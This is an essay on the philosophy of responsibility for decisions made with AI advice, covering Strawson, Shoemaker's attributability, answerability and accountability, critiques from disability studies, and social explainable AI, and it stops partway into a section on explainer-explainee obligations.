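# Responsibility in Explaining and in Decisions Made with AI Advice

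## What it means to be responsible for a decision

A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision to the person who makes it. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, doctors use them to look for signs of cancer in medical images, and courts use them to estimate how likely a convict is to reoffend. Many run on machine-learning models whose inner workings even their developers cannot follow. Researchers in explainable AI try to give people a usable account of why a system recommended what it did. When a decision made with a system's advice harms someone, people want to know who is responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, write that this matters in practice because victims need justice and compensation, and policy-makers need guidance.

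*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) examines responsibility through three versions of a hiring case. In the simplest, Herbert, a human-resources manager filling an important management post, rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. Herbert has no serious psychological impairment. April can fittingly blame him and can take legal action under a statute such as Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act.

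Without Herbert, the company's hiring system screens, ranks and selects applicants by itself, and it puts April last because she is a Black woman. April seems to have been wronged, but no person excluded her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias (2004) for a harm that it seems someone should be responsible for, although nobody meets the conditions. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If the gap stays open, both women have suffered harm and neither can blame anyone. Yet many people built, bought and ran the hiring system, while nobody contributed to the disaster, so it seems that April should have someone to blame. For readers who do not share this intuition, Baum and colleagues add an argument from incentives, which is that people who can expect blame for a bad decision have a motive to decide carefully.

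In the last version, Herbert is back at his desk and the system only advises him. It recommends rejecting April, again because of a bias against Black women, and Herbert follows the recommendation. He has no explanation for it, but the system is accredited, which gives him good grounds to believe it is free of such faults. Is he responsible for discriminating against her?

### One word, several relations

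The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1968) told a story about a sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. In the passage quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Responsibility*, the captain says that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court finds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. The storms are clearly not responsible in the same way as the captain.

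The storms have causal responsibility. A faulty gasket can have it too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* observes, though nobody blames the gasket. In the hiring case, the cause of April's rejection is Herbert's prejudice, or the ranking software, or the software and Herbert's decision together. Engineers use "responsible" in this sense when they trace a failure to a component. They mean that the failure depended on how the component performed, and they imply nothing about blame.

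Moral responsibility is the relation that makes praise or blame fitting. Philosophers distinguish different kinds, and Baum and colleagues mean the kind David Shoemaker calls accountability, which makes a person a fitting target of anger or gratitude for how she regards others. Someone can cause harm without being accountable for it, as when a small child sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, or an adult does so with no reason to expect one.

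Herbert also has responsibilities that come with his job. He has to find the best candidate without unfairly counting anyone's race or gender against them. Hart called this role responsibility, and it exists whether or not anything goes wrong.

Finally, a person can be morally responsible for something without being legally liable for it, or the reverse. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff 2009) gives examples from English criminal law. A guest who carelessly breaks his host's vase deserves blame but has not committed criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. A person can, however, be guilty of letting polluting matter into controlled waters without knowing it or having any way to know it. Duff thinks such a conviction is unjust. Liability without fault is easier to defend when it means paying damages, and Baum and colleagues mention it as one way to hold companies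 liable when no individual deserves blame. Under such a law, April could win compensation from the company with the fully automated system even though there would be nobody for her to be angry with.

Blame concerns what someone has already done, while role responsibility concerns what someone still has to do. People routinely divide up role responsibility, as when a doctor has to prescribe the right drug and the patient has to take it correctly. In the fully automated version, there may be no one to blame for the decision, but someone still has to find the bias and stop the system from ranking the next applicant in the same way. A manager who neglects his duty can expect to be blamed for it, and Baum and colleagues suggest that the grounds for blaming Herbert weaken if he lacks what he needs to fulfil his role.

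### Control and knowledge

Whether Herbert is to blame depends on two conditions that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the agent had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting, and the epistemic condition requires that she knew enough about what she was doing. In Duff's vase example, the guest is not to blame if he broke the vase because a running child slammed into him and sent him stumbling into it, since he had no control over breaking it. He is also not to blame if he broke it by opening a door that someone had just put it behind, since he had no way of knowing it was there.

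"Knew enough" needs spelling out. Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, taking it for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, he would plausibly have to be aware of four things:

- what he is doing (starting the treadmill with Mary on it)
- its moral significance
- its likely consequences
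- the alternatives open to him

Philosophers dispute each item. Some hold that John must believe his act is wrong, while others hold that he need only believe it will hurt Mary. Some deny that he must believe he had an alternative. Baum and colleagues do not require actual awareness, but the agent must at least be in a position to know her action "under relevant descriptions".

The phrase about descriptions matters most in Herbert's case. The same act can be flicking a switch, turning on a light and, because of a wiring fault, electrocuting a neighbour. A person may know it under the first two descriptions and have no way of knowing it under the third. When Herbert follows the system's recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting an application but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for discriminating against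 April, though he may well be responsible for rejecting her.

Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him for what happened to Mary's arm, but indirectly, because his earlier failure left him ignorant. Baum and colleagues rule out this kind of blame for Herbert by stipulating that the hiring system has an accreditation he reasonably trusts. His excuse depends heavily on that stipulation. A manager who had heard complaints about the software and never followed them up would have a much weaker excuse, and so, arguably, would one who knew that hiring software in general has a record of bias.

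Herbert would obviously lack control if the company's software let him confirm recommendations but never overrule them. He can also lack control when the software lets him do both, and explaining how requires the idea of acting for reasons.

### Acting for reasons

In the sense that matters for responsibility, agency is the ability to act for reasons, and an agent is a being that has this ability. To act for a reason is to take a consideration to count in favour of an action and to act on it. The standard example of an agent is a normal human adult, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that responsible agency probably comes in degrees, and children are the obvious evidence.

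Many philosophers tie responsibility to reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. The best-known account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's (1998). A man under hypnosis does not guide his own behaviour, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. By contrast, blame fits the prejudiced Herbert because he was able to recognise that April's race was no reason to reject her, and to act on that, but did not use this ability.

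Fischer and Ravizza allow a responsible agent to miss some good reasons, so long as his responses to reasons form a sensible overall pattern. If he accepts one reason as sufficient, he should accept a stronger one too, and he must be able to recognize some moral reasons. Their test applies directly to the process behind the action and only indirectly to the person. This choice goes back to a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt (1969), in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones performs the act for his own reasons without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by pointing to the process that actually produced his act, which was his own ordinary deliberation and was responsive to reasons. Critics have since tried to reach the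 same result while attributing the ability to respond to reasons to the agent, as most people would.

This test is demanding for a manager who works from recommendations on a screen. Suppose Herbert has accepted several hundred recommendations and now accepts each new one without opening the file. He is free to click "reject", but he would click "accept" whatever April's file contained, so his decision does not respond to the reasons for or against her. He may still be indirectly responsible, because he let the habit form. Baum and colleagues mention in passing a related difficulty that Herbert would face even if he were attentive. If he cannot see the considerations behind the recommendation, he cannot weigh them or act on them, so his lack of knowledge becomes a lack of control. Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia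 of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a minority treat knowledge as a component of control. Herbert's situation makes the minority view look attractive.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Whether Herbert is responsible is a separate question from whether other people hold him responsible, since they can be wrong. For example, April may be furious with him even if he had no way of knowing about the bias, and people may never blame him if he is prejudiced but hides his motives.

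The classic account of holding people responsible is P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). It focuses on what people feel towards one another, rather than on the older question of whether anyone could be responsible if earlier events made every action inevitable. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt would give me cause for a degree of resentment that the accident does not. Strawson called emotions such as resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference in people's actions, and they rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of regard. When a colleague makes that demand on April's behalf, the feeling is indignation, and when Herbert makes it on himself, it is guilt.

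Strawson noticed that pleas made for people who have caused harm work in two different ways. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are reasons not to resent someone for this particular injury, but he remains the kind of person towards whom resentment can make sense. "He's only a child" is a reason to think that he isn't, or isn't fully, that kind of person. Later writers follow Gary Watson in calling the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. Herbert's plea that he knew nothing of the bias is an excuse, and it would be strange and rather insulting to offer him an exemption.

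When we exempt someone, we move towards what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see the person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We can fear, pity or even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him. People sometimes take this attitude towards normal adults too, to relieve the strain of involvement or to make policy. A company that logs how often its managers overrule the software, so that it can redesign the screen, is for the moment treating Herbert as a component. The objective attitude is also the natural one to take towards the hiring system, which engineers retrain, patch or withdraw. Strawson thought that people could not live with one another this way for long. Sommers, in *The Objective Attitude*, finds the prospect less bleak and argues that the objective attitude is compatible with parts of some attitudes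 commonly contrasted with it.

A harder dispute is about which comes first, being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer 2018) uses analogies to explain two standard readings of Strawson. On one reading, responsibility is like fashion, where a garment is fashionable only because of the norms of the people who care about such things. On the other, it is like the colour red, which human eyes are needed to pick out but which belongs to the object whether or not anyone looks. The fashion reading is awkward for April because if a whole industry came to accept that nobody answers for what its software recommends, she would have no fact about responsibility left to appeal to.

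Explaining oneself is part of being responsible. In another of Duff's examples, you come home to find that I have driven into your parked car, and you expect me to explain before you blame me. I may have swerved to miss a child. If I shrug and walk off, you can criticise me for that alone, even if I did swerve for that reason. April can likewise expect Herbert to explain why she lost the job. But Herbert may need an explanation himself before he can be responsible for discriminating against her, since without one, as Baum and colleagues argue, he may not be in a position to know what he is doing. He is the explainer when he answers April, and the explainee, the one who seeks or receives an explanation, when he turns to the system. This raises three questions. Can an AI system that explains its advice bear any responsibility itself? What must the person who takes the advice know in order to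 answer for the decision? And how is responsibility divided among the system's users, the organisations that deploy it and its developers?

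## Three kinds of responsibility, and agents who have only some of them

April could be angry at Herbert, despise him for the sort of man he is, or think that he judged the applicants badly. Shoemaker holds that these reactions correspond to three kinds of responsibility, one of which is accountability, and that a person can have one kind without the others.

Shoemaker came to this view by thinking about people who fit badly into Strawson's division between those we resent and those we exempt. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker (2018) observes that our feelings about many of them are mixed. Someone in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may be unable to make good decisions about her future and still be kind. Some autistic people decide well once they have all the facts but have great difficulty recognising some facts, especially about what other people think or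 feel. He calls these people marginal agents, meaning they are open to some of the responses by which we hold one another responsible but not to others. His other examples are people with clinical depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, psychopathy or an intellectual disability, and people who had terrible upbringings.

Gary Watson pointed out that the people Strawson exempted can show ill will, since a psychotic can be hostile and a sociopath indifferent. If ill will is what makes resentment fitting, it is unclear why they should be exempt. Shoemaker answers that "will" can mean three things: a person's character, her judgment or her regard for others. Someone may be able to show ill will in one of these senses but not in another.

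### From two faces to three kinds

Watson drew an earlier version of the distinction in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), where he separated attributability from accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it shows what she is like, and she can then be evaluated for the virtues and vices that appear in her thoughts and actions. Watson called this aretaic appraisal, after the Greek word for excellence. To hold her accountable is to go further and make demands on her, with some sanction if she fails to meet them. For the sanction to be fair, she must have had a chance to avoid it. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, recalls Watson's example of someone who takes a job keeping order at a dance hall. When the crowd turns unruly, he has no control over it, but his employer may still fairly sack him because he could have turned the job down.

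T. M. Scanlon and others later developed a different account, on which a person is responsible for whatever others could, in principle, ask her to justify. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that Scanlon had conflated attributability with answerability and neglected the importance of accountability. Shoemaker therefore distinguished three kinds of responsibility, and in his book *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015) he matched each to a pair of emotions.

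### What each kind involves

Shoemaker calls these emotions sentiments. He thinks they occur in all cultures and can persist even when the person feeling them judges them to be misplaced. Each combines a feeling, an appraisal and an urge to act, and he distinguishes them mainly by the urge. Admiration, for example, combines a feeling of uplift, an appraisal of someone as admirable and an urge to be like that person. An emotion is fitting when its appraisal is correct.

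| Kind | What people appraise | Pair of emotions | Urge that goes with one of the pair | Capacity the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Quality of character | Admiration and disdain | Admiration: to emulate the person | Cares and commitments |
| Answerability | Quality of judgment | Pride and regret | Regret: to change how one decides | Access to "instead of" reasons |
| Accountability | Quality of regard | Gratitude and anger | Anger: to confront the offender and seek acknowledgement | Empathy |

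Attributability requires a character, which Shoemaker also calls a deep self. It consists of cares, which are emotional dispositions, and commitments, which are stances about what is worthwhile. Cares and commitments usually cluster together. For example, a nurse may be patient both because she feels tenderness towards her patients and because she is convinced that they deserve her time. Animals and very young children may have no character in this sense, and a purely compulsive act may reveal nothing about the person's character. But according to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, an agent can meet the requirement without being able to recognise the force of moral reasons.

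Answerability requires more, because when we ask someone why she did something, we are usually also asking why she did it instead of not doing it. She can answer only if she can see the considerations against doing it as reasons. Similarly, regret makes sense only for someone who could have seen the point of taking the option she passed over. Pride and regret are emotions about one's own decisions. Their counterparts towards other people include approval, disapproval and disappointment.

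Accountability depends on regard, which is roughly taking other people seriously. Anger is the fitting response to a slight, which need not be a moral wrong. An angry person wants the offender to see what happened from her side and acknowledge it, so her anger fits only someone who could understand and meet that demand, which takes empathy. Talbert reports that Shoemaker describes two forms of empathy: seeing what matters to another person as an apparent reason for oneself, and feeling what the other person feels.

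The prejudiced Herbert has all of these capacities. If his contempt for Black women is a settled part of him, it merits disdain. He also treated April's race as a reason to reject her instead of weighing her record, which merits disapproval. And he did not take her seriously, which merits her anger. These three reactions to ordinary adults so often occur together that the differences between them are easy to miss.

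Even so, a single act can involve one kind of responsibility without another. Someone may behave thoughtlessly on a whim that shows a lack of regard but reveals nothing about his character, in which case anger fits but disdain does not. A person may also be capable of only some kinds of responsibility, because each depends on a different capacity. Shoemaker holds that none of the three kinds is necessary for any other. He thinks this explains our mixed feelings about marginal agents, since some of our responses to them fit and others do not. It also raises the question of whether an AI system could have one of the capacities and lack the rest.

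Abelson, in *Responsibility from the Margins*, another review of the book, raises a worry about fit. Even if people tend to respond to slights with anger, it doesn't follow that they ought to, and perhaps nobody deserves anger without free will. Shoemaker answers by separating whether someone is responsible in a way that makes anger fitting from how severe a reaction he deserves, which might involve free will. This keeps the theory out of the free-will debate, but it also means that judging someone accountable settles little about punishment.

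### Four marginal cases

Shoemaker argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are attributable and accountable but not answerable. Suppose a woman with such a disability lends her sister's car to a stranger, who never brings it back. She has trouble weighing reasons against one another, so it would be less than fitting to criticise her for poor judgment. Her sister can still be angry and ask her to feel what it is like to lose the car. That appeal is concrete and doesn't require weighing reasons, and Shoemaker thinks many people with mild intellectual disabilities are fully capable of responding to it. He therefore needs evidence that their ability to weigh reasons is impaired and that their ability to respond to such appeals is intact. Impairments of judgment come in degrees, so judgments about answerability should too, and the woman may be perfectly able to answer for simpler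 choices, such as how she spends her Saturday.

Psychopathy is nearly the reverse. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes a condition marked by superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and, above all, a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths have characters, and that disdain for their cruelty is fitting, but he denies that they are accountable. They can work out what other people want, and use this to exploit them, but they cannot appreciate another person's interests as mattering in the way that person does.

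It is less clear whether psychopaths are answerable. In his own summary of the book, Shoemaker says that they are capable of certain evaluative judgments and that regret and pride may be fully appropriate for them. Talbert reads him as allowing this only in a weakened sense, and Abelson as allowing it to some degree. The readings are compatible if psychopaths are more answerable for some things than for others. A psychopathic fraudster can weigh money against the risk of prison, so it makes sense to ask him why he took the risk. It makes much less sense to ask why he gave no weight to his victims' distress if he never saw it as a reason.

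All of this depends on what psychopaths are like. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, criticised Shoemaker's earlier argument from psychopaths' lack of emotion to their insensitivity to moral reasons, and from there to their lack of criminal responsibility. Finlay found ambiguities at several steps, including what the emotional deficit is and what "insensitivity" means, and concluded that the argument either shifts between meanings or conflicts with the empirical evidence. The later verdict on accountability is narrower, since it concerns anger and not criminal law, but it still needs a precise account of the deficit. Psychopathy is also a continuum with a conventional cut-off, so saying flatly that psychopaths are not accountable is too simple.

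Dana Nelkin argues that people who cannot respond to moral considerations only appear to be cruel. If so, they would lack responsibility in the attributability sense as well. Talbert (2021), by contrast, argues in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that they can be cruel.

Shoemaker classes people with what he calls high-functioning autism, like psychopaths, as attributable and answerable but not accountable, though he stresses that the two groups belong there for different reasons. This is the least convincing of his verdicts. He describes a difficulty in reading other people. An autistic man who misses the signs that a friend is upset may be dismayed when she tells him, and may at once treat her distress as a reason to act. That appears to satisfy one of Shoemaker's own descriptions of empathy, and Shoemaker says that some autistic people decide well once they have the facts. It would be more natural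 to excuse the man for what he failed to notice than to conclude that anger at him is never fitting.

Shoemaker's discussion of dementia starts from the idea that kindness can survive the loss of sound decision-making. Kindness is a character trait, so it can be fitting to admire a patient who is gentle with the other residents even if it would be pointless to ask her why she refused her medication. Her gentleness might also merit gratitude if she can still take other people's feelings into account. How far this holds depends on the stage of the disease. Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, also cites research in which people described their loving feelings fading towards spouses with Alzheimer's. This may be partly a response to lost capacities and partly exhaustion.

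Shoemaker draws on psychological and psychiatric research for what marginal agents can and can't do, but he relies mostly on reflection for how we respond to them. He calls the intuitions he tests the theory against "rough hewn". This limits how much the cases can prove. A relative's mixed feelings might show that a patient is responsible in one way and not in another, but they might also show that the relative is tired, frightened or badly informed.

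### Smith's case for a single kind

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's 2011 article, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for something if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, meaning her judgments about what is a reason for what. It must make sense to ask her to justify it, even if nobody is in a position to ask, whereas it makes no sense to ask a man to justify his height. The view covers far more than deliberate actions, because beliefs, emotions and even what a person notices usually reflect what she thinks is important. Someone who sincerely holds egalitarian opinions may still find herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire him. Smith holds her answerable for that, because a person's avowed opinions do not settle what she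 treats as a reason.

Much of the dispute concerns feelings that seem to have no reasons behind them. Shoemaker's example is a mother who judges her serial killer son to be worthless but can't stop caring about him. Her love shows who she is, but asking her to justify it seems pointless, so Shoemaker holds that the love is attributable to her but that she is not answerable for it. Smith replies that the love probably rests on reasons. A woman who had given the boy up for adoption at birth and never had contact with him again would presumably not feel it, which suggests that the mother is responding to the history she shares with her son. Smith admits that she cannot prove that every such feeling rests on reasons, and that Shoemaker cannot prove otherwise.

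Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, offers Smith some help. Shoemaker argues that a demand for reasons is an attempt to communicate, and that it is pointless if the other person, as he is, has no reasons to give. Hubbs replies that a person can be answerable without having an answer. He draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be a good question even when the honest reply is "no reason". The question never applies to a puppy that has destroyed the couch, but it does apply to a man who knows that nothing supports his racist attitudes and still lets them guide what he does. He is open to criticism precisely because he has no answer. Hubbs seems right about this man, but his argument is less persuasive for the mother, because her love is not obviously a mistake she ought to correct.

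Smith also argues that attributability, even if it exists, isn't responsibility. In 2011 Shoemaker tied attributability to the psychological elements that explain someone's motives and attitudes. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much about the motives of a person who has it, yet most people would not hold her responsible for the disorder. Smith imagines a speaker who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and takes it back. Smith concludes that even words such as "coward" presuppose answerability.

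The theory in Shoemaker's book is less exposed to this objection because it takes character to consist of cares and commitments, and a merely compulsive act need not express either. Smith's theory faces a similar problem. Someone who stays indoors for fear of contamination appears to judge that contamination is dangerous, which would make her answerable for her fear. Smith calls this a serious concern and says she would try to show that the required connection to judgment is missing in such disorders.

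### George, Martha and the loud party

Smith also challenges the distinction between answerability and accountability, which Shoemaker had illustrated with two stories about a married couple. In the first, Martha drops hints every year about the anniversary present she would like, and every year George misses them and buys her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed and stops hoping for anything better. In the second, she discovers that George has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought that Martha holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

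Smith thinks the two failures differ greatly in seriousness but involve the same kind of responsibility. She changes the first story so that Martha loses patience and tells George, with evident resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. George and his conduct are the same as before, so it would be odd if Martha's outburst had changed the kind of responsibility he bears. This is a very strong objection to the original examples, because Shoemaker had described accountability partly in terms of sanctions, and how severely people react to someone does not determine what kind of responsibility that person has.

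Shoemaker's later work instead bases the distinction on the difference between judging and perceiving. *Empathic Control?* describes a party host whose loud music is keeping a neighbour awake, and gives three explanations of why he doesn't turn it down. He may dislike her and be glad to annoy her. He may see her lost sleep as a reason to turn the music down but give it too little weight because he is enjoying himself. Or he may be having so much fun that he never thinks about her sleep. The neighbour can fittingly be angry with the host in all three cases, although he has made a bad judgment about reasons only in the first two. In the third, he has made no judgment about her sleep.

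Shoemaker sets out a natural reply for Smith, which is that people tend to notice what they value, so the host would have noticed if he had thought his neighbour important. Shoemaker answers that what strikes someone as a reason need not match what he judges important. He compares this to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees only the duck can't make the rabbit appear through willpower or the conviction that it would be good to see it. In another of his examples, Ayisha comes home upset because her boss asked only the men in a meeting for their opinions. Her husband Rahul starts planning what she should do about it. She asks him just to understand what it was like, and he tries, but all he can see is a problem to solve. There is little reason to think Rahul judges Ayisha's feelings unimportant. Shoemaker thinks he is still open to criticism, as long as he has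 a working capacity for empathy.

Smith could say that Rahul's way of seeing things is itself a spontaneous judgment, since she already counts some of the ways things strike us as judgments. She suggests that her disagreement with Shoemaker may ultimately be about whether spontaneous moral intuitions embody evaluative judgments, and she doesn't think experiments have settled that question. The choice between the two theories then makes little difference in George's case or Rahul's, because each theory can explain why the man is open to criticism.

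The disagreement matters more in the case of the woman who lent out the car. If Smith is right that every form of blame presupposes answerability, then either the sister's anger is out of place or the woman's judgment is good enough for her to be answerable. Shoemaker can say that the anger is fitting but the criticism of her judgment is not. The case for three kinds of responsibility relies heavily on marginal agents, because ordinary adults have all three capacities and so provide few clear tests of whether the capacities support separate kinds.

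### Anger that will not get through

Talbert's objection concerns accountability. Shoemaker holds that anger at a psychopath does not fit because it has no communicative point, since the psychopath cannot appreciate what he has done. Talbert agrees that anger often aims to communicate but doubts that it always does. A devoted Mafioso, torturer or slave-owner may be so committed to his outlook that nobody expects moral anger to affect him, yet such anger does not seem inappropriate. People can also be angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything.

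Shoemaker can reply that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy, which the psychopath lacks. He can say something similar about the dead, who may have been able to recognise the wrong when they committed it. These replies distinguish both cases from the psychopath's. But if anger can fit people whom it has no prospect of reaching, then the hope of getting through to someone isn't what makes it fitting, and Shoemaker needs another reason for insisting that its target be capable of listening. He might say that a person who could have shown us regard, and did not, has slighted us in a way that someone incapable of regard has not. That is reasonable, but it bases the requirement on what a slight is and no longer on what anger communicates.

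Talbert suggests that a form or aspect of anger may respond simply to another intelligent being's unjustifiable cruelty toward us. He would count this as blame. It would fall outside accountability in Shoemaker's sense, so Shoemaker's theory could survive, but disdain would no longer be the only strong moral response that could fit a psychopath's cruelty. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) extends the criticism to the other competence requirements that Shoemaker uses to separate the kinds of responsibility. If those requirements are poorly motivated, Talbert argues, it may not be possible to distinguish three kinds as Shoemaker hopes. Talbert's view has an obvious attraction for someone a psychopath has hurt, because it allows that her anger can be fitting.

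### Disabled people as test cases

Other critics object to using marginal cases at all. In *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies*, Ciurria objects that philosophers of responsibility have treated disability as a problem or a test case, and have asked what to do with "impaired" people without asking those people about their own agency. She mainly criticises Strawson, along with later writers who favour therapy over punishment. She argues that the usual debate leaves disabled people with a choice between resentment and pity, or between prison and compulsory treatment, and that both options take away their freedom and deny that they can run their own lives.

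Ciurria borrows an example from August Gorman about a woman with ADHD who gets distracted and arrives late for dinner with a friend. The friend might resent her for not caring enough, or pity her because she can't help it. Gorman suggests that both responses may be wrong, because the expectation of punctuality suits some minds better than others and need not bind everyone in the same way, so the friends can just have dinner. On this view, the mistake is in the standard the woman is supposed to have failed, and studying her capacities more closely would not reveal it.

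Tremain (2024), in *When Moral Responsibility Theory Met My Philosophy of Disability*, makes the more sweeping charge that theories of responsibility help to produce and legitimate injustice to disabled people, because they present disability as a natural disadvantage of individuals when it is really an effect of power. Another question is whose reactions count as evidence. *Responsibility and the Exclusion of Neurodivergent People* (2024) grants that Strawson's exemptions match the common sense of an average educated person in a rich Western democracy, but objects that this is only one cultural standpoint. The same question arises about Shoemaker's appeal to "our" ambivalence. He believes the underlying emotions are common to all cultures, but even if they are, people in different positions may disagree about when those emotions fit.

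A defender of Shoemaker can reply that he meant his theory to replace the all-or-nothing exclusion that Ciurria attacks. The theory allows people with dementia or intellectual disabilities to merit admiration or gratitude, whereas Strawson's examples suggest only management and care. Shoemaker also hoped to offer practical advice to caregivers and loved ones. In *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, he describes the exclusion of people with psychological disorders from relationships and accountability as systemic discrimination that cuts them off from friendship and fellow-feeling and denies them recognition. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover's interviews with violent patients at Broadmoor, a psychiatric hospital in England, many of whom had suffered abuse, humiliation and a lack of recognition as children. If being denied recognition contributes to some disorders, exempting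 people from accountability may make their condition worse, though whether holding them to account can improve it is a separate question.

In the same chapter, Shoemaker considers two models of disability. On the medical model, a disability is a flaw in a person that experts should try to fix. On the social model, society creates the disability through barriers and prejudice, which it should remove. He thinks neither model is enough when people are shut out of accountability, and he proposes breaking the link between accountability and personal relationships, so that someone exempt from accountability need not lose those relationships. This meets only part of Ciurria's complaint, because he still decides who is accountable by looking at individual capacities, an approach she rejects in favour of accounts on which responsibility belongs to relationships.

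The late dinner guest shows why Shoemaker would find it hard to stop appealing to capacities. If she cares about her friend and was late only because she got distracted, he can agree with Gorman that she didn't slight her friend and that there was nothing to be angry about. But Shoemaker also describes a father who enjoys his golf so much that he loses track of time and leaves his daughter stranded at school for two hours, and Shoemaker counts this as a blameworthy failure of regard. The two cases look much alike from the outside, so treating them differently requires knowing something about what each person was able to notice. Disabled people are often the best source of that information about themselves.

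Sofia Jeppsson, a philosopher whom Ciurria discusses, sometimes hallucinates that demons are chasing her. She reports that she still chooses how to respond during these episodes, and may run, call a friend or reconsider what she believes. Strawson wrote of "hopeless schizophrenics" as a group to exempt from responsibility, but by Jeppsson's account, she can weigh one course of action against another while hallucinating. Shoemaker requires this capacity for answerability.

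## What explainer and explainee owe each other, and how children learn these roles

When April asks Herbert for an explanation, or Herbert asks the hiring system for one, the exchange can fail, and the explainer isn't always at fault. Herbert may tell April the truth in terms she cannot follow, but he may also have nodded along to the system's explanation without understanding it. Shoemaker asks what a person must be capable of to answer for a decision. Researchers in social explainable AI (sXAI) have taken up the further question of what that person owes her partner in the conversation. They treat an AI explanation as an interaction between partners who adapt to each other, and they borrow much of their account from research on how adults help young children.

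### Explaining as a joint activity

One of their examples is a job-seeker who takes advice from a deep-learning system. The system compares her with similar clients and recommends a very unusual combination of further training. It isn't obvious what the system should explain. She may want its reasons so that she can challenge them, or she may be willing to follow the advice and want to know what to do next. Her needs can also change during the conversation. Once she knows a little about a new field, such as health services, she can ask questions she would not have thought of at the start.

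Proponents of sXAI think that earlier work on explainable AI is badly equipped for such a conversation, for three reasons. First, developers have often regarded an explanation as complete when it accurately describes the inside of the system, assuming that this information is enough to produce understanding, whoever receives it and whatever she wants it for. Second, developers who do personalise explanations rely on a profile of fixed characteristics, such as the user's expertise or personality, which leaves out how much she has understood so far, and that changes from one minute to the next. Third, developers tend to assume that the gap in her knowledge exists before the conversation and stays the same throughout, but in everyday life people often discover what they don't know only while someone is explaining something else to them.

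The criticism of completeness is partly fair. A learner driver doesn't need to know how the engine works, and a full description would only hinder her. But if the job-seeker wants to challenge the recommendation, she also needs an accurate explanation of how the system reached it.

On the sXAI account, the partners construct an explanation together. As they talk, they work out what needs explaining and what kind of understanding is enough. To do this, they have to monitor each other for signs of understanding or confusion, such as a question, a frown or a long pause. Clark and Krych (2004) had one person instruct another in a building task, and found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Monitoring clearly helps people complete a task together, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it also helps them learn.

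The explainer uses what they learn from monitoring to scaffold the explainee's understanding. Scaffolding is support that lets someone do what she cannot yet do alone and, when it succeeds, builds her ability to do it. Proponents of sXAI add that the explainee can scaffold the explainer too, since her reactions help the explainer find a better explanation. This stretches the term, because a puzzled look is useful feedback but doesn't usually build an ability that the explainer lacked.

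They also describe the process in semi-formal terms. C is what the explainee understands at a given moment. The explainer cannot observe C, so he or she forms an estimate, M, from the explainee's behaviour. The goal, G, is what the explainee needs to understand, and it may change along the way. At each point, the explainer compares G with M and chooses the next step according to the difference, Δ(G, M). The sketch does not specify how to measure this difference or which signals to rely on. In this account, the explainer stops once M matches G, so if M is wrong about C, the explainee is left confused.

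### What each partner owes

Explanations between people tend to follow a recognisable sequence. The linguist Miriam Morek (2012) identified five jobs that the partners complete together: establishing that the topic is relevant, settling what needs explaining, setting out the procedures, concepts or causes, closing the explanation, and moving on to other talk. People already know this sequence before a conversation begins, so they have some idea of what to expect from each other.

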